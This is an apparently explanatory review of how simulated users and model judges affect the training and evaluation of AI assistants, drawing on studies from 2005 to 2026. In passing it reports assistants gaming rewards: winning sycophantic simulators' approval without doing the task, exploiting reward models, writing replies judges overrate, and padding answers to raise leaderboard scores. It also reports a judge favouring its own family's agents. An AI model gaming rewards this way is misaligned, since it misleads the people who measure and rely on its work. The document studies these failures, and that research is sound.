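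Making a simulator more human-like therefore helps when it corrects behaviour that affects the agent's result, provided that the correction doesn't expose another error. A developer can find these behaviours by changing one at a time in the simulator and checking whether the agent's score changes. They can then use recordings of real people to check how common those behaviours are.

The answer depends on the agent. Shorter messages made little difference to ratings in document writing, but a large difference to the keyword search engine in Zerhoudi and colleagues' tests. Wording may also matter more for an agent that must act on exact details. If dialect explains why Seshadri and colleagues' agent did worse with AAVE speakers, a simulator that left out dialect would overestimate how well the agent serves those customers.

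## Do assistants trained on simulated users serve people better?

A simulated user's flaws matter more in training than in evaluation, because the agent adapts to them. Suppose a simulated customer approves any reply that ends with an offer of further help. In evaluation, if an agent makes that offer in one conversation out of 50, the flaw adds at most two percentage points to its success rate. In training, the higher score leads the agent to make the offer more and more often, until the score barely reflects the rest of its work. Sycophancy is a more realistic flaw. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulators agree with an agent's mistakes, so the agent can learn to win approval instead of completing the task. AlpacaFarm's over-optimised assistants exploited a reward model in much the same way.

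The agent also keeps changing during training, which takes the simulator further and further from the recorded conversations on which researchers validated it.

### Flight-booking strategies in 2005

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005) by training a flight-booking system separately on three simulated callers, the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models. The system had to obtain the origin, destination, date and time. Each of these four details could be unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible situations. The system learned which questions to ask and which details to confirm in each situation. It lost one point per turn and gained 20 for a complete booking.

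To compare the resulting strategies, the researchers gave 25 points for each detail obtained and 25 more for confirming it, minus one point per turn. The best hand-written system had scored 108.2 with real callers. The strategy trained on the bigram caller scored 129.9 with that caller but only 62.9 with the Pietquin caller. It had learned to repeat details back without asking anything, as in "You're flying to London." The bigram caller tended to respond to this, but the Pietquin caller often said nothing, so the system wasted several turns.

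The strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin callers did well with all three callers. But every strategy opened by asking for all four details at once, while the hand-written systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Real callers would probably have hung up or given long answers that the speech recogniser misheard. Testing the strategies on other simulators couldn't expose this problem because none of the simulated callers reacted badly to the opening question.

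Schatzmann and colleagues checked whether recorded calls that resembled a learned strategy had gone better, rather than trying the strategies on real callers. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram one. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether asking for everything at once would work, because the recorded systems asked for much less.

### Restaurant systems tested on people

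*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) added a test with real people. The researchers built six simulated diners, trained a separate restaurant-booking system on each, and had 100 crowdworkers try each system. Three of the simulators followed hand-written rules, and three had learned what to do from recorded conversations. For their wording, some filled in templates, some reused real users' sentences, and some generated their own.

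The third column below shows the average result in the paper's cross-tests, leaving out the simulator used for training. In the last column, a partly solved problem counts as half.

| Simulator used for training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, real sentences | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
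| Learned, real sentences | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Rules, templates | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

A system's success rate with the simulator it was trained on barely predicted how it ranked with people (a Spearman correlation of 0.14). Its success rate with the other five simulators predicted this much better (0.83), though neither correlation is precise, because there were only six systems and the human figures had margins of error of five to seven points. Tests with the other simulators also greatly underestimated how well some systems did with people. The system trained on the learned simulator with templates succeeded 54% of the time with other simulators but solved 78% of people's problems.

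Ten volunteers had also read simulated conversations and rated the simulators. They gave that simulator the highest overall rating, but the system trained on it ranked fifth out of six with people. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators kept to the most common paths through a conversation. For example, they rarely asked whether there was anything else on offer, while the other simulators had rules that made them ask. The systems trained on the learned simulators therefore got little practice at answering that question.

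### Assistants that differ only in their simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a similar experiment with language models. They started every assistant from the same model, which had 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user. All the main simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

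- The plain role-playing simulator received a goal and instructions to act as a user.
- A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message.
- A third version also had a random persona, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. This is the approach that Naous and colleagues took with UserLM.

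Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns. Two language models scored it from 0 to 10, and the average was the assistant's reward. The scoring models were given the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation. Each assistant trained on about 100,000 conversations.

The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with checklists for judging the assistant's next reply. They used different judges from those in training, so an assistant that had only learned to score well with the training judges would gain less. They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

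| Simulator used for training | Score with that simulator (0–100) | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant with people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 88.5 | 55.4% | 50.6% (46.5–54.9%) |
| Role-playing, real opening | 86.8 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing, persona | 83.8 | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% (54.3–61.8%) |

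Before training, the assistant scored 68.5 with the plain role-playing simulator. Training raised this by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. People preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained on plain role-playing in 57.3% of their choices (53.4–61.1%). The scores in the second column run in the opposite order to the WildBench results. High scores are harder to get from some simulators than others, so a developer who picked the assistant with the highest training score would have picked the one that did worst of the four on WildBench.

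People preferred the better assistant by a modest margin, about 58 choices to 42. They described it as more personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long-winded when they wanted something short.

Part of that improvement may have come from the opening messages. The fine-tuned simulator continued from a real user's first message, while the plain role-playing simulator invented its own. On WildBench, the assistant trained on plain role-playing met 53.6% of checklist items. Adding real openings raised this to 56.6%, and the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met 61.5%, so real openings accounted for more than a third of the difference. People never compared the fine-tuned simulator's assistant with one trained on either of the better role-playing simulators.

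### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also trained assistants on simulators of different sizes and tested the assistants on WildBench. The role-playing simulators in this experiment were the version with personas.

| Simulator used for training | Parameters | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-playing, Qwen3 | 14 billion | 60.0% |
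| Role-playing, Qwen3 | 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 75.0% |

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but the whole gain came from the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Doubling from 7 to 14 billion made no significant difference. Size may also help role-playing simulators slightly, although the paper concludes that it doesn't. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained on the larger Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained on the smaller in 53.3% of cases, with a margin of 2.7 points. Still, the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-playing one. A developer with recordings of real users would do better to fine-tune on them than to pay for a bigger role-player.

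### Can other simulators replace a human study?

Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant on simulators it didn't train with could be a practical substitute for testing it on people. They tried every assistant with every simulator, plus a new one fine-tuned on later conversations with different assistants. The judges were the same as in training, and scores run from 0 to 100:

| Simulator used for testing | Untrained | Trained on plain role-playing | Trained on role-playing, real opening | Trained on role-playing, persona | Trained on fine-tuned |
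|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The scores in the table correctly indicate which assistant people liked best. They also show that the other assistants' gains depended on the simulator used to test them. The assistant trained on plain role-playing gained 20 points with its own simulator but only 12 with each of the two fine-tuned simulators. The assistant trained on a fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 24 points with all five.

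But 12 points is still a large gain, and people noticed no improvement. The most likely reason is that changing the simulated user doesn't change how replies are scored. If an assistant has learned to write replies that the two judges overrate, it will get high scores no matter who it talks to. On WildBench, where other models judged the replies, the same assistant barely beat the untrained one. The difference in tasks may also have contributed, since people did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many kinds of goals.

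Cross-testing is useful for rejecting an assistant. If its gains shrink sharply with an unfamiliar simulator, they probably depend on quirks of the simulator it was trained with. Gains that persist may still not help real people, particularly if the same judge scores both tests.

### How far the result extends

Suh and colleagues got nearly the same WildBench results with an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters, but both assistants are tiny by current standards. A stronger model may already do what they learned from the fine-tuned simulator. The human study also covered the kind of task where the choice of simulator mattered most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-playing was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, but there was no significant difference in maths and coding. All the conversations were in English.

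The researchers trained each combination of assistant and simulator only once, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. A second run with the same simulator might have produced a somewhat better or worse assistant. Both assistants always replied to the same conversation, so the study measured which reply people preferred at each turn. If one assistant asked a useful question early on, the other would have benefited from it too.

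Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with a simpler method that uses no simulator. The assistant wrote the next reply in recorded conversations, and that reply was scored. On WildBench it was level with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator (49.3% of wins, with a margin of 2.8 points) and beat all three assistants trained on role-playing. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. When tested with simulated users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The human study did not include the simpler method, so it can't show whether simulating users is worth the extra effort when a developer already has recordings.

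### Role-playing users can still help

An earlier study found clear benefits for people from training on a role-playing simulator. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play the user and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to look ahead. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns and scored how the conversation turned out:

reward = task success + engagement − length penalty

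Task success depended on a known answer, such as whether the finished code passed its tests. A language model judged engagement, and the penalty grew with the amount of text the user had to read and write.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks which method the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness favoured the first reply, but an evaluation that considered the later conversation favoured the second, because it led to code that worked.

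Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers write documents with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. With roughly 60 people per assistant, the difference in ratings is borderline statistically significant, but the other results also favor the trained assistant.

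Suh and colleagues used the same writing tasks as this study and found no benefit from training with plain role-playing, so the simulator can't fully explain the different results. The studies also used different assistants and rewards, and Wu and colleagues asked people to rate a whole session with one assistant. What the assistant had to learn may matter too. Even an unrealistically polite simulated user has information the assistant lacks, and that may be enough to train the assistant to ask questions.

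Training with simulated users may not teach an assistant when to stop asking questions. After training on coding tasks, CollabLLM's assistant asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions in a separate test, up from 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information. If simulated users always answer patiently, training does little to discourage this. Wu and colleagues did not train a second assistant on a fine-tuned simulator, so they could not test whether more realistic simulated users might help.

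### Simulators built for training

Newer simulators are meant to give agents more useful practice. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulators on WildChat to write a private assessment of each reply before answering it, including a rating from 1 to 5 that serves as the assistant's reward. This method matched training with separate judges while using less than half the compute. The idea is sensible because real users often rephrase a request without mentioning that the last answer was bad. However, the simulators learned from assessments written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the reward still reflects a language model's guess at what users thought. The simulator also supplies both the conversation and the score, so a single misunderstanding of users can distort both.

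Phan and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator, MIMESIS, on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They also identified 13 kinds of awkward behaviour in those conversations, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements once the work is under way. They then rewarded the simulator for behaving in these ways at plausible moments. Teaching rare behaviour addresses the weakness that Shi and colleagues found in simulators that learned only the common paths.

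Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both in eight environments with nine unfamiliar simulators. The agent trained on MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised its average to 31.1. Four of the nine simulators came from other research projects, and one of those shares training data with MIMESIS. But the average gain from training on MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 was 3.4 points both with those four and with the five general-purpose models, so shared data probably doesn't explain it.

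This cross-testing is stronger than that of Suh and colleagues because it uses more simulators from more developers. However, it compares two ways of training without comparing either to no training. All nine test users were also language models, so if they share a blind spot, as the three simulated callers did in 2005, the agent may have learned to rely on it.

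## Do validation tests notice a faulty simulator?

Every validation score rests on the assumption that a worse simulator would score lower. Researchers can rarely check this, because they don't know a simulator's faults before they test it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by adding faults to simulated users themselves, to test whether validation scores would fall. Search researchers had earlier done something similar, damaging search engines to test simulated users.

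### Adding faults on purpose

The experiment started from people's real sessions with agents. A language model summarised each session as a profile of what the person wanted, their requirements, how they wrote and when they would be satisfied. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that person twice with the same agent, starting from the same opening message and files. One replay used the normal profile and instructions, while the other contained one deliberate fault, such as an instruction to accept broken work.

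A test is *sensitive* to a fault if the faulty replay scores lower than the sound replay of the same session. Suppose a test gives three sound replays 80, 70 and 60 points, and their faulty counterparts 70, 70 and 50. The average drop is 6.7 points. The sound replay scores higher twice and ties once, so counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. Zhou and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the 95% confidence interval for the average drop was entirely above zero. For scores that describe a whole population, they drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and required a drop in about 97.5% of the samples.

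They adapted four existing sets of tests:

- SimulatorArena's tests compare the simulated user's writing and behaviour with the real user's, and also include a Turing test and ratings of the assistant.
- *VISTA* (2026) is a toolkit that gives each simulated user a profile, a goal and some background knowledge. Its tests check that the user's messages are consistent with all three.
- SWE-Together's tests measure how many of the real user's requests the simulated user makes and whether it keeps to the original task. They also count corrections and signs of frustration.
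- The User-Sim Index compares simulated and real customers as populations.

A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if any of its scores fell reliably. The table shows the results for the first three sets. The User-Sim Index detected none of the faults.

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its mistakes | No | No | No |
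| Is never satisfied, because the real user disliked a different agent's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken or incomplete work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops after at most half as many messages as the real user | No | No | Yes |
| States every requirement in its first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants something else, such as a case report instead of a court petition | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets requirements that weren't in the opening message | No | No | Yes |
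| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches to another language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnoses technical problems for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults and VISTA detected five, but a developer who ran all three would have detected every fault except favouritism. Zhou and colleagues' own suite, which scores ranking agreement, population fidelity and individual fidelity, detected all ten.

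Favouritism is the most worrying fault for anyone comparing agents, and it is hard to see in a single conversation because a user who is pleased with mediocre work can still sound natural. The new suite detected it because the simulated users' ranking of the agents moved away from the reference ranking, but Kendall's τ fell by only 0.04 on average, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. With SimulatorArena's ratings, τ fell by 0.03, and the interval only just reached zero. Swapping a single pair of the nine agents changes τ by about 0.06, so the difference between detecting the fault and missing it was very small.

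### Faults that raise the score

When the simulated users approved broken work, the combined scores based on SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together all went up. When every replay had this fault, the faulty population scored higher than the sound one in almost every comparison.

Some of the individual measures help explain this. In SimulatorArena's tests, a user who approves everything also rates the interaction higher, by about one point in this experiment. In SWE-Together's tests, corrections fell by about seven per session, which counts as an improvement. These measures are sensible for judging an agent, because a good agent needs fewer corrections, but poor for judging a simulated user, who may have stopped correcting things that were still wrong.

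The new suite had a similar weakness. One of its scores compares simulated and real users by the mix of messages they write, such as bug reports, new requests and instructions to carry on. When all the simulated users approved broken work, this score fell in every draw. When only a quarter of them did, the faulty population scored higher than the sound one about 86% of the time. Presumably the normal simulated users complained more than real people do, so adding some uncritical ones brought the overall mix closer to that of real users. In practice, a simulator is also more likely to approve bad work in only some sessions than in all of them.

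Stopping too early raised the score for a similar reason. The normal simulator wrote more messages per session than real users, and the suite scores session length by dividing the smaller average by the larger. Suppose people write 8 messages and the simulator writes 20, which gives 8/20, or 40 points out of 100. If the simulated user quit after 4 messages instead, the score would rise to 4/8, or 50 points. In the experiment, cutting sessions short also made the mix of messages more like that of real users. The score for message mix rose by an average of 18 points, and the faulty population scored higher than the normal one in all 200 draws.

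SWE-Together's tests easily detected early stopping because they check whether the simulated user makes the real user's requests, and the share of requests it made fell by about 18 percentage points. The new suite also detected the fault, but through its checks on individual users, not its population scores.

### Keeping sound simulations and rejecting faulty ones

A developer who wants to discard bad simulations has no fault-free copy of each one to compare it with, so they have to set a threshold and keep whatever scores above it. Zhou and colleagues call this *filtering*. A test can be sensitive to faults and still filter poorly.

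Suppose a replay of an easy session scores 90 without the fault and 80 with it, and a replay of a hard session scores 60 without the fault and 50 with it. The fault lowers the score both times, so sensitivity is perfect. But a threshold of 70 accepts the faulty replay of the easy session and rejects the fault-free replay of the hard one.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds. Here, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound replay scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. In this example, the sound replay scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

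Zhou and colleagues pooled 2,636 replays, each with one of five faults that affect individual users: the wrong goal, forgotten requirements, a different style, a different language or too much technical help. Their best score for separating these from sound replays, which measures whether the simulated user keeps the real person's style and standards, had an AUROC of 0.62. The best scores from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55. A threshold that admitted only 5% of the faulty replays kept 10% of the sound ones, too few for this to be a practical way to filter training data.

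The same score separated faulty replays from real people's sessions much better, with an AUROC of 0.90. I give this figure less weight because sound simulations also differ from real people. A score that separates people from simulations will do well on this comparison even if it can't distinguish sound simulations from faulty ones.

Filtering worked better for whole populations. When every replay with the favoured agent was faulty, the new suite's ranking score had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the best score from the other suites. When only 10% of those replays were faulty, the ranking score's AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues don't report a filtering result for SimulatorArena's own ranking measure, which had nearly detected favouritism.

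### Was it a fair test?

The researchers chose the faults, grouped them under the same three levels that their suite measures, and designed the suite after seeing where the others failed. Ten out of ten is therefore expected, and it is little evidence that the suite would catch faults that someone else might choose. For example, none of the ten was a simulated user who claims to have done something it hasn't.

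The detection rule also favours suites with many scores. A useless score has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of six independent useless scores passes is about 14%. The User-Sim Index had only one score, and Zhou and colleagues tested only its behavioural part. It was also designed for customer service, not for people building games and logos, so its failure to detect any faults here doesn't show that it would miss the same faults in customer service.

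What counts as a fault is also debatable. In one unspoiled replay, a person wanted help starting a YouTube channel. The real user chose alternate history as the subject, while the simulated user chose digital mysteries. The simulated user got perfect scores for keeping to the goal on both VISTA and SWE-Together, but the new suite's judge called the different subject a major change of goal. The perfect scores may have been right, because the real user had picked the subject from the agent's suggestions and might well have picked something else from another agent's suggestions.

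People also found the faults hard to see. Human raters asked to pick the faulty replay from each pair were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. Even for the switch of language, accuracy was only 68%, and the two raters gave the same answer for just 10% of the pairs, which suggests that they approached the task differently. Some of the instructions may also have had little effect on how the simulated user behaved, which would leave little difference for any score to detect.

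Model judges produced most of the scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the profiles and labelled users' reactions, so it may have made the same mistakes at several stages. The finding that scores can rise when a simulator gets worse is more reliable than the comparison between suites, because it holds for the new suite as well as the suites it was compared with, and how the score works often explains the rise.

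### Did the simulated user follow its instructions?

Benchmarks such as τ-bench give the simulated customer written instructions, which makes some faults easier to define. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn the instructions for 375 tasks into 2,141 specific requirements, which a second model checked. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each simulated user had met them. A conversation passes only if the user meets every requirement that applies.

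In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one requirement. The most common violation was giving information too soon. One simulated phone customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Volunteering information this way changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, so success rates don't help detect it. But in successful conversations, the agent used about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information. Simulated users abandoned or changed their goal much less often, but this lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

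An agent can also have the same success rate with two simulators that differ widely in how often they follow their instructions. On the telephone-support tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Sonnet met all its requirements in 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Jain and Sandhu could check the judge on these tasks because the customer has to operate a simulated phone and the software records each action. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer failed to take a required action. The judge passed 23 of those 54 (43%) on every requirement. In one conversation they describe, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. This is a small version of the experiment with deliberate faults, except that these faults occurred naturally.

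*ARGUS* uses a similar judge with 12 pass-or-fail checks for errors such as invented facts, broken constraints and ending too soon. It also introduces a simulator that keeps a list of what the customer still has to do. With this simulator, the simulated user committed a violation in 33.6% of the agent's successes, compared with 48.1% to 60.6% for five other ways of prompting a simulator. These rates are higher than Jain and Sandhu's, but the two studies used different checks, agents and simulators.

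Fixing violations can move an agent's success rate in either direction. With a large Qwen3 model as the customer, the ARGUS method raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline tasks. One Qwen3 model was both the agent and the judge in these tests, and the researchers checked the judge themselves.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses this sort of check to flag trials that a simulated caller has spoiled. The caller had ended the conversation too early in 63.9% of 714 flagged trials.

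All these checks measure whether simulated customers follow their rules, but real customers often give their name before anyone asks. Jain and Sandhu say that their score doesn't measure realism. A simulated customer that never breaks a rule may fairly test what the benchmark's designers intended and still be unlike the people who will use the agent.

### When the judge is the weak point

An evaluation can fail even when the simulated user plays its part well, if the judge who reads the conversation can't tell whether the agent did its job. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this by impairing the agent instead of the simulated user. They ran 12 versions of a customer-service agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and impaired four of them by limiting the length of its replies or the number of steps it could take. Three people then read conversations without knowing which version each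 came from.

One version had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.64 out of 7, higher than seven of the eight working versions. The ratings for each version probably come from only about a dozen conversations, but satisfaction didn't help to predict success in the whole sample either. The raters were satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), almost the same as its failure rate across all 150 (57.3%).

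A language model judge that saw only the conversation did little better than chance at picking out successes. But when it also saw the task and the agent's tool calls, 20.0% of the conversations it approved were failures, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

That better-informed judge ranked 25 agents in almost the same order as their actual success rates, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it chose the worse agent in 31% of pairs, compared with about 1% of pairs that were further apart. Some of those mistakes may not be real, because each agent's measured success rate was uncertain by several points.

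Bodhwani and colleagues also found a naturally occurring case of the favouritism that the four existing suites had missed. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points (out of 7) larger for Claude agents than for other agents. Both judges still gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents, although a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had completed the most tasks.

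Averaging four judges left the error on close pairs unchanged at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. The error fell to 14.8% when agents were not ranked if the difference between their scores was too small to distinguish from noise, but this left more than half of the close pairs without a winner.

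## Cases in which a simulator passed its checks and still misled

Experiments with deliberate faults show what a validation test can miss, but not whether such misses have misled anyone. Showing that requires a case in which a simulator passed a stated check, someone drew a conclusion from its results, and later evidence overturned or weakened that conclusion. This excludes simulators that nobody had checked against people, however wrong they turned out to be, and faults that researchers found before anyone relied on the results.

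Two well-known systems meet this standard: iEvaLM, which simulates people looking for a film, and AlpacaEval, which simulates people choosing between chatbots' answers. Simulated survey respondents and simulated experiments do not meet it.

### iEvaLM and the leaked film title

Researchers used to test conversational recommenders, chatbots that suggest things such as films, on recorded conversations. The chatbot had to name the film from the recording, and if it asked a question, nobody answered. In *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) thought this was unfair to ChatGPT, which had asked for clarification in 36 of 100 sampled failures. They built iEvaLM, in which a language model plays a user who wants a particular film and talks to the recommender for up to five rounds.

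The main measure was Recall@10, roughly how often the wanted film is among the recommender's top ten. On ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, ChatGPT's score rose from 17.4% with recorded conversations to 44.0% in free conversation with the simulated user. It reached 53.6% when the recommender could only ask about predefined attributes, such as genre.

The simulator passed two checks. Annotators compared its side of longer conversations with the original human side, and found it more natural in 35% of pairs and less natural in 17%. Wang and colleagues then had five people take the simulated user's place in a sample of 100 conversations:

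| Recommender | Recall@10 with simulated users | Recall@10 with people |
|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 18% | 21% |
| BARCOR | 21% | 25% |
| UniCRS | 33% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 56% |

A random ranking of four systems would match people's ranking only one time in 24. Wang and colleagues concluded that their simulator was "a reliable alternative to human evaluators".

Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found that many of the conversations gave the answer away. Sometimes the simulated user named the film it was supposed to describe. Sometimes the recorded conversation that it continued had already named it. Zhu and colleagues reran iEvaLM and left out the successes that involved a leak. They also built a new simulator, SimpleUserSim, which receives a description of the film but not its title. The table shows Recall@10 on ReDial:

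| Recommender | Recorded conversations | iEvaLM, rerun | iEvaLM without leaked successes | SimpleUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.4% | 53.9% | 27.1% | 49.0% |
| UniCRS | 21.5% | 45.4% | 24.5% | 28.4% |
| KBRD | 16.9% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| BARCOR | 17.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.5% |

The fourth column probably exaggerates the damage. Suppose a film's title leaks in 50 of 100 conversations, and the recommender succeeds in 30 of those and 20 of the others. Leaving out the 30 successes with a leak but keeping the 20 failures with a leak gives a success rate of 20 out of 70, or 29%. In the conversations without a leak, the recommender succeeded in 20 of 50, or 40%.

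Results with SimpleUserSim give a better estimate of how much the leaks raised scores, although SimpleUserSim also handles small talk differently from iEvaLM. ChatGPT kept most of its improvement over recorded conversations, but UniCRS's improvement shrank from 24 points to 7 and KBRD's disappeared. KBRD also fell from third place to last. The results still support the conclusion that ChatGPT benefits from conversation, but the evidence that existing recommenders also benefit is much weaker.

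The human check couldn't expose the leak because the people who replaced the simulator had the same instructions, including the film they were supposed to want. The check showed that the simulator behaved roughly like people who already know the answer, whereas people who ask for a recommendation usually don't know it.

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) analysed 467 conversations in which people used nine recommenders and said whether they were satisfied. Among the versions trained on ReDial or drawing on it, the one based on ChatGPT satisfied 45.3% of users, BARCOR 29.8%, UniCRS 10.2% and KBRD 8.1%. ChatGPT ranked first, as it had in Wang and colleagues' test, but BARCOR ranked above UniCRS, reversing their order in that test. The same reversal occurred on a second dataset. The order changed partly because satisfaction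 and recall measure different things. Slow replies or misunderstandings frustrated some users even when the recommendations were relevant.

Removing the target film doesn't make a simulator reliable either. Bernard and Balog gave a simulated user only general wishes, such as a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman, and its ranking of the nine systems correlated with people's satisfaction at a Kendall's τ of only 0.37. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* goes further and has simulated users discover their preferences gradually. Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that they tend to accept most film suggestions, while real users reject nearly half.

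### AlpacaEval and long answers

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm. A language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and a public leaderboard ranks chatbots by how often their answers win. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 69.2% of the time, while another crowdworker agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time. The judge's ranking of systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, although the developers caution that this figure is based on only nine systems.

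The judge was also checked for a preference for longer answers. When one answer was clearly longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time, so its bias looked similar to theirs. High agreement with people could not rule out reliance on length either, since a rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched the crowdworkers' majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points below a real person.

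The bias mattered more once developers could compete for places on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy it was to raise a score. By then, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline, so its own win rate was 50% by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when it was prompted to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise.

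Their correction estimates how much of each win is due to length:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The *model* term is the difference in quality between the chatbot and the baseline, and the *instruction* term accounts for some instructions suiting one of them better. The *length* term grows with the difference in length between their answers, but levels off when the difference is very large. Once the formula is fitted to the judge's choices, setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. For example, if a chatbot is no better than the baseline but its longer answers make the length term 0.6, it wins logistic(0.6) ≈ 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

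The correction moved some chatbots a long way on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Chatbot | Average answer length (characters) | Original win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
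| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

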